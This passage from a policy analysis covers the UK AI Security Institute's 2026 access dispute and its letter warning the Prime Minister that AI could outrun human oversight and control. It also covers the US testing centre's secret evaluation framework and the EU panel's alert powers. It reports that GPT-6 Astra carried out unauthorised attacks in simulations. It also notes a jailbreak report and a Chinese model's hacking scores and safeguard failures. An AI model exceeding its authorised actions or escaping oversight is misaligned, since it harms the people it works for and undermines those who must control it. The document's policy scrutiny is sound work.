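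British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, but the government played this down in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story the next day.

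Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that American officials said they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. One official told Politico that this applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That claim is hard to reconcile with the early testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished reviewing it first. Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. OpenAI would not comment.

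On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, reports that companies could again give the institute early access without falling out with the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and names Google DeepMind, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again.

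Newspapers reported the reversal 17 days after the first report of the request, but nobody has published the dates of the decisions themselves. Butcher also blames the White House for the loss of Mythos 5.1. If that is right, the restriction began by 1 September and lasted about six weeks.

The accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had, since Stan describes a request while Butcher describes an order. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which knew from the forced withdrawal of Mythos in June what could happen if it refused.

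The dispute exposed a weakness in voluntary testing that was easy to miss while everyone cooperated. The institute needs the company's consent, and an American company may also need its own government's. Either can block testing without breaking a promise that a British court could enforce. This affects the newest models, for which a warning would be most useful. Once a model is on sale, the staff can test it much as any customer could, but they have lost lead time. They could not test Mythos 5.1 at all, because no British organisation could use it.

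A body that relies on goodwill might also avoid offending the people who provide it, but there is no sign that the institute did so here. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story and at an awkward time to criticise an American company, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot see any studies that the staff decided not to publish.

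### Critics and defenders

Some critics think the institute's position will get worse. The Next Web quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calling the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against McBride's prediction for now, but it doesn't remove Washington's motive for restricting access.

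Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and thought the loss went beyond Britain, because the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If he is right, leaving the institute out makes it more likely that a problem will go unnoticed.

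Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that in under three years the institute gained early access that no other government outside the United States had, without a law compelling companies to grant it. Its staff also help companies repair their safeguards, and engineers may be more open with a partner than with an inspector. The institute's founders hoped in 2023 that companies would trust it with information they would not share with each other.

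Compulsory testing would solve less of the problem than Newton-Rex suggests. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. That rule would give the institute leverage over a product like GPT-6 Sol, if OpenAI wanted British customers badly enough. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, even though thieves could steal such a model and use it against British targets. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models, and warned that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months.

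The government's plans that month did not include compulsory testing. Butcher reports that Narayan was about to argue, in a speech on 12 October, that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Narayan was expected to announce legal changes that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, report more of the security breaches that involve AI. These reports would help the government learn about attacks that had already happened.

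## The institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the speed of AI development. The next afternoon Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. One of them, Liam Byrne, asked about AI advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep it safe. Burnham replied that he had received a letter from the institute the day before, read two passages aloud and published the full letter that afternoon. The letter is the clearest public example so far of an AI safety institute giving a warning.

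### What the directors told Burnham

In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell say that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The worry is that if a model helps design its successor, the successor arrives sooner and can then do more of the work of designing the next one.

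Their second claim is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable systems. From this they conclude ("We believe, though remain highly uncertain") that on the current course AI could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, and that the harm could be significant.

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's closing point that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is the best argument for the letter's timing, because if proof arrives only with the event, a body that waits for proof can never warn in time. But if the evidence would look unclear whether or not an acceleration was coming, unclear evidence cannot reassure anybody, and it is hard to say what finding would lead the institute to withdraw the warning.

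Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had fallen from eight months to under five by February, with newer models, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If a model can complete one-hour tasks today, doubling every eight months would raise that to almost three hours in a year, while doubling in under five months would raise it to more than five.

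These figures support the claim that AI is advancing quickly. They are much weaker evidence of the cause, since more computing power or more engineers could also shorten the doubling time. The most discussed evidence that AI itself is responsible came out on 5 November, in a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders have to take a good part of the estimate on trust.

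Some press coverage made the letter sound more definite than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, credits the institute with writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that the MP published, Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those are Burnham's own words, spoken between the two passages that he read out. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) and CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) both attribute them to Burnham. The directors had said that nobody knew how far the process would go, but within hours a news agency had attributed the prime minister's stronger statement to the institute. This exaggerated the institute's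 message, whereas warning officers more often worry about officials who play a message down.

### How well it worked as a warning

The letter's strongest point is its recipient, a named person with the power to act. It was also clearly not routine reporting. The directors stated a judgement that went beyond their evidence, which the institute had avoided a year earlier when it told readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast. They did so outside any publication schedule and without a duty to warn, since the institute's mission is only to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

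The directors' reasons for writing are less clear. The METR study had alarmed many people in the field, and in the week before the letter a cyber-attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The committee hearing also gave them an occasion to write. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but not whether he had asked for it to be written. The timing suggests some coordination. The directors wrote on a Sunday, a day after Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a day before he was due to face MPs.

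A requested letter can be as honest as a volunteered one, but if the institute writes only when a prime minister wants to hear from it, the arrangement will fail under a prime minister who does not. There is also no sign that the directors had fixed a threshold for writing in advance. The passages that Burnham read or the press quoted don't mention a particular finding that triggered the letter, and the evidence in them built up over months.

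The doubling time of under five months dates from February, five months before Burnham took office and nine months before the letter. If ministers first learned of it in November, the institute was slow, but it may well have told them privately much earlier. The public knows about this letter only because Burnham chose to release it, and a prime minister has little reason to release a warning he ignored.

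The quoted passages contain no dates and no numerical probabilities. When "highly uncertain" advisers say that something "could" happen, a prime minister cannot tell whether they mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, or whether he has six months or six years to prepare. Others were more specific about timing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Nine days before the letter, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expected recursive self-improvement as soon as the following summer.

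The same passages contain no request to Burnham. Writers who do not want advisers to become advocates would approve, but even Proctor's lower standard requires a distinct decision, and it is debatable whether Burnham faced one. "AI may outrun our control of it" is alarming, but it does not specify what a prime minister has to decide, or by when.

### The four principles

Burnham supplied the actions himself. He told the committee that he wanted international agreement on four principles, which Downing Street calls guardrails:

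1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

On the third principle, Burnham suggested in the committee room that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a phrase missing from his office's official announcement. This would be the most important change for the institute. Its staff now mostly test models that a company has chosen to share, whereas someone working inside the company might see how much of the research AI was already doing.

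Burnham will promote the principles through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027. He hopes to have a "Manchester Compact" on AI ready for the leaders' summit that November. Before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He followed up with the two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), which Downing Street published that evening.

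None of these steps compels an AI company to do anything. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so the institute still depends on their consent as much as it did during the access dispute two months earlier.

The government was more concrete about cyber-attacks. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation of the attack and a rapid review of every department's defences. The government promised to amend its cyber security bill, but the amendment only commits it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The government also said it would publish a national cyber plan on 9 December. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add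 a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

Most of these measures would have made sense even if the letter had never mentioned recursive self-improvement. The main response to the directors' central concern, losing control of AI that advances too fast, was diplomacy, with a summit almost a year away. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. If the most worried people are right about the following summer, the leaders would sign their compact several months after the event it was meant to prevent.

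### Did the letter change Burnham's mind?

One reading is that expert advice changed Burnham's position. He told MPs that they should see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", and he named the institute as one of the sources of his intervention. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), describes his government's AI policy as more lenient than the rest of Europe's and says the letter had sent a chill down his spine. On this reading, the institute fulfilled its purpose as a warning unit, since it told Burnham something serious and he was talking about AI differently a day later.

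The other reading is that Burnham was already changing course and the letter gave him something authoritative to quote. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and that while preparing for the G20 he had picked up comments "from various quarters" pointing to a change in Britain's posture. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the date on the letter. He said some people in the laboratories had told him that intervention was needed. The Budget had already allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services such as hospitals.

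The message was not new either. In September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that several pioneers of AI had warned that the world was unprepared for an "intelligence explosion". Burnham could already have known that serious people were worried before de Zoete and Burnikell told him.

The second reading fits the dates better, because governments do not usually prepare a cabinet committee, a set of international principles and a plan for a summit between a Sunday and a Monday afternoon. But Downing Street says that Burnham's view came partly from conversations with the institute's staff "over recent days", so the letter may have put in writing a warning that they had already given him in person. The letter probably did more to help Burnham make his case in public than to change his mind. A prime minister who repeats the fears of AI executives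 may be asked about their commercial motives, so it is easier to quote officials who have tested the models.

### Parliament, the companies and the sceptics

Byrne welcomed the four principles and pointed out that they echoed many of those in a report he and other MPs had published two weeks earlier. He asked about Anthropic's redactions, and whether the leading companies would really go along with the principles. Burnham answered that he had been talking to them directly and that "even they are becoming worried". He gave the committee to understand that the companies wanted guardrails, but did not say whether they would hand over the evidence.

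Anthropic announced measures of its own at about the same time. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that the company delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to build the next one. Linford writes that OpenAI and Burnham "followed", which would mean the prime minister was joining a movement that a company had started. But Amodei and Burnham had spoken by telephone two days before, so it is hard to say which of them followed the other.

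The United States may be harder to persuade. ABC News contrasts Burnham's position with that of Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of November, Burnham was crediting Trump with the word "guardrails" when using it in front of MPs, but their shared use of the word is far from an agreement on inspectors.

In *Hyster-AI*, published three days after the letter, Higgins (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement sounds concerning but calls the panic over it unfounded, arguing that fears of AI spiralling out of human control have no basis in reality. This is a stronger claim than any the directors made. To support it, Higgins would need to show why recursive self-improvement cannot start, whereas the directors say only that nobody knows how far it will go.

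Others ask who gains from the alarm. Twelve days before the letter, Salvaggio noted that METR had close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a related argument in the New York Times on 5 December. As Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, AI companies profit from panics, and Anthropic's share price jumped on the Monday when Amodei called for more regulation and a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken a widely used form of encryption.

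This objection is weaker against the institute, which sells nothing and has no share price, but it still applies to some of the evidence. The institute can measure for itself the longest hacking task a model can complete. To find out how much of a company's research AI now does, however, the institute needs records that only the company holds, and the company decides which ones to show.

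## The US centre for AI testing, from safety institute to CAISSI

Burnham published the British institute's warning the day after he received it. That same year, the institute's American counterpart moved closer to the White House and told the public less. The American unit is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the US Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

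### Three names and three mandates

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute used the language of President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The leading companies volunteered to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" and to share details of their models with the institute.

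In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its new mandate, which Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* reproduces in part, made it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas. Two were about promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, two were about keeping it secure, and the other was to "track strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI". This last area gives the centre a watch function, in which staff look for changes in which country is ahead.

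By October 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the same sentence as the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". It goes on to give the centre these tasks, among others:

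- lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- assess American and "adversary" systems, and how widely people are adopting foreign ones
- look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the "Intelligence Community" on evaluations
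- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

The mandate doesn't require the staff to warn anyone or specify who should hear about an alarming result. Other agencies appear in it as partners in designing and running tests. The word "demonstrable" narrows the job further. The British directors wrote to Burnham about AI that speeds up its own development, a danger they said might not be provable until it had begun. An American official who followed this mandate closely would have had reason to avoid that subject.

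Some members of Congress wanted the centre to do more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that in 2025 the House committee on China said the centre had a role in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" security risks from Chinese AI. Predicting and preparing for risks are much closer to a warning office's work than anything in the centre's mandate.

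### How the centre sees new models

Like the British institute, the centre depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the government renegotiated the older agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary.

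The centre's own evaluations are unclassified, so classified testing depends on other agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, some tests use nuclear weapons data, and others need a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a hostile government would like to steal. Both kinds of test require very secure computers, so the memo proposed that the centre borrow classified facilities from the energy department's laboratories until it had its own.

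The centre has agreements with the companies and works with the intelligence agencies, so its staff can get unusually good access to information that companies and the government keep secret. But it is short of money and leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

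### An evaluation of a Chinese model

The centre's best-known publications are about Chinese models. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released the model on 16 June with weights that anyone could download.

The staff gave the model nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage, from crashing the program to taking control of it. In PortBench, a test the centre keeps private, the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

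| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The science scores are almost level because the questions have become too easy to separate good models. The harder tests show a wide gap.

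To compare models over time, the staff put them on a single scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

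The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. As with any open model, users can remove the safeguards altogether.

The centre could run Z.ai's model on its own servers without the company's permission, but only after Z.ai had released it publicly. It needed the developers' permission to test the American models, but could start before their release. For the capability tests, staff used versions of GPT-5.5 and the two Anthropic models with some safeguards switched off, which are not available to ordinary customers.

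NIST released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. Private testers were faster, and on 25 June Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. NIST's findings were less alarming, perhaps because building a working attack is harder than finding a flaw. A defender who waited for NIST's assessment would have had a better estimate of the threat but three weeks less to prepare.

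The assessment is good evidence of what one model could do in the summer of 2026. It makes careful judgements about the present, for example that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open model at its release. It doesn't estimate when an open model will match Mythos Preview or recommend any action.

The July assessment was also unexpected. Five weeks earlier Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, had relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre no longer published its research. By early December that was too broad, because NIST's list of publications included the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during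 AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Both are about method, though, and in late November the centre's web page still featured the July assessment as news.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order starts by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", then sets out a way for the government to see powerful models early:

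1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
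4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The order says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have authorised one, because compulsory licensing would need a statute.

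The testing centre has a small part in the framework. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency were to design it, and NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the new assessments may build on the centre's evaluations. The trigger is also narrower than the centre's mandate, so a model that was unusually good at helping to make a biological virus, but only average at hacking, might not be covered.

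The order's strengths as a warning system are that it creates lead time, names an official who decides, and sets a threshold before the event, much as tsunami centres do. But tsunami centres publish their thresholds, so a coastal mayor knows in advance what an alert will mean.

### The interventions of summer 2026

The government's first big intervention, on 12 June, bypassed the new procedure, which agencies had until August to design. Officials used export-control law to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. Transformer calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

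Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the government began approving the lists of organisations allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most restricted models, according to CNBC's sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary and that the sources disagreed. The September request to hold back new models from British testers fits the same pattern.

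Officials finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". A company would understandably hesitate to refuse after what happened to Anthropic in June.

The framework doesn't cover open models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), so it wouldn't have applied to GLM-5.2. The public can read the government's 21-page assessment of that model, but not the rules for the American models that the framework covers.

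### The move towards the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

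By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Neither account establishes that the three officials have formally moved, but both describe a shift in which the testers would answer to people who can intervene in a release without waiting for a report to pass through the Commerce Department.

### Action without a public warning

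Under the framework, a test result that makes a model "covered" can lead directly to talks about who may use it, so a warning could lead to action. That would solve the problem in the invented hospital case, where nobody called the official who could act.

There is little public evidence that the centre's work has led to action in this way. The best-documented intervention seems to have begun with a company's complaint. The centre's findings may have influenced the later restrictions, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is secret.

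The order does provide ways to warn some groups other than the public. It lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws. Both arrangements are voluntary, so neither creates a duty to tell anyone.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies for more information about the AI testing framework, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Later in September the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents, but in November the national cyber director's office refused to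 release the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves, for the same reasons that the British institute keeps some of its tests private. Companies may also share less if their rivals can read the results, and a government that has found a serious flaw may need a few weeks to fix its own systems before disclosing it.

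But these reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre published scores and methods but kept its most sensitive questions private. The government could likewise publish who decides, what kinds of ability count and how a company can appeal, without releasing test questions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, lists basic questions that remain unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Answering these would probably not help a hacker.

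Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Mistakes are a risk even if every official is honest. If officials restrict a harmless model for secret reasons, outsiders may never learn that it was a false alarm. When a tsunami centre evacuates a beach and no wave comes, by contrast, everyone finds out and the staff can adjust the rules.

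Being closer to the White House might give the testers a route to the president like the one the 1979 warning officer had in an emergency. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The move could also end the confusion of having several departments deal with the same companies.

Critics object that officials may bend the findings, or how they are used, to suit the president. Some fear that the White House could soften results in deference to the AI industry, and others that it could use them against companies it dislikes. After the June intervention, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority seemed to be "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, R Street Institute, 2026). Transformer was less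 sure, and found it hard to tell safety concerns from a grudge. Publishing the test results would make the two easier to distinguish.

The 1979 warning officer was also close to power, but had a written task and a duty to look for interpretations that differed from the prevailing one. The centre's staff lack that protection. Their mandate comes from the administration, Congress had not put the centre into law when the Federation of American Scientists' memo appeared in 2025, and the acting director has another full-time job. A tester who brought unwelcome news to the White House and was told to drop it would have little formal basis for refusing.

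The arrangement could still work well for the trusted partners. A power company on the list might get a new model weeks before its attackers do and use the time to repair its systems. A small hospital not on the list would have to rely on whatever the government chose to tell it.

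## The EU's scientific panel and its power to issue alerts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about an AI model they think is dangerous, and the office must then decide whether to act. This is probably the closest any AI law comes to a formal power to warn. The American centre's mandate doesn't mention warning anyone. The EU panel has existed only since June 2026, and there is no public sign that it has sent an alert.

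### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or close partners such as Norway and Iceland. Members can't be employees of an AI company, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

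Most current members work in universities, according to the European Commission's web page on the panel. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium. Other members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who criticised Anthropic for leaving out the British institute in September.

The panel depends on the Commission for its secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Members adopt their own rules of procedure by majority vote, but only with the secretariat's agreement. This gives the AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, a say in the rules for sending them.

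### What an alert must contain and what happens next

The European Commission's *Article 90* page says the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, the category with the strictest rules. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also include a model below this threshold if it has similar capabilities or impact.

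The panel can issue an alert on the basis of suspicion, which is a low standard, and with little paperwork. An alert must name a contact at the company and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. Members may add other information, including anything they have gathered themselves. At least half of the members plus one must vote for the alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are full.

The AI Office must evaluate the alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises those powers in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can demand information and documents from the company, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the company to assess and reduce the risks and protect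 the model from hackers.

Before using any of these powers, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It must also assign three panel members to advise on the measures. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require the office to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for data.

The qualified alert suits a danger from one model and one company better than a general trend. The British directors could not have used one to raise their concern about the whole industry without naming a particular model. The panel would have to raise such a concern in an opinion or a meeting, and neither would trigger the two-week deadline.

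### An invented alert

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a panel member at a university tests a newly released model and finds that it can take over simulated electricity substations of a kind common in Europe. The member can start preparing an alert without asking the AI Office. The regulation sets no deadline for drafting and voting, so assume they take two weeks. On 15 March, 31 members vote in favour and the panel sends the alert through a secure online channel. The AI Office has until 29 March to decide.

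The office can extend that deadline. If it asks on 25 March for the full test records, the alert no longer counts as complete until the records arrive. If they arrive on 5 April, the new deadline is 19 April. The regulation does not limit how often the office may ask for more information.

A member who only suspects the danger and needs the company's test results to make the case would have to wait longer. Only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, can ask for company data. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the data, and a third of the panel must authorise it. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the company's trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the company for the data.

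| Step | Member already has the evidence | Member needs company data |
|---|---|---|
| Member raises the danger | 1 March | 1 March |
| A third of the panel authorises a data request (assumed: one week) | Not needed | 8 March |
| AI Office decides on the request (limit: two weeks) | Not needed | 22 March |
| Company replies (assumed: four weeks) | Not needed | 19 April |
| Panel votes and sends the alert (assumed: two weeks) | 15 March | 3 May |
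| AI Office decides on the alert (limit: two weeks) | 29 March | 17 May |

The process takes four weeks if the evidence is already available and eleven if it isn't, even if the AI Office never pauses the deadlines. At the end, the Commission has only decided to start using its powers. By the British institute's figures, criminals might have an open model of similar ability as little as four months after the closed one, so eleven weeks would use up more than half of that time.

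In an emergency, everyone would probably move faster. The AI Office can decide how to respond to an alert on the day it arrives, and it doesn't need an alert to open an inquiry.

The confidentiality rules create another difficulty, because only the rapporteur and two colleagues may see the data that the company hands over. Even if all three vote for the alert, it needs at least 28 more votes from members who have not seen the main evidence. Some of them will be reluctant to accuse a company without seeing it.

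### "May", not "must"

Under Article 90, the panel "may" provide an alert, so members who see a danger and decide not to report it haven't broken the law. The European Systemic Risk Board, by contrast, has a duty to warn.

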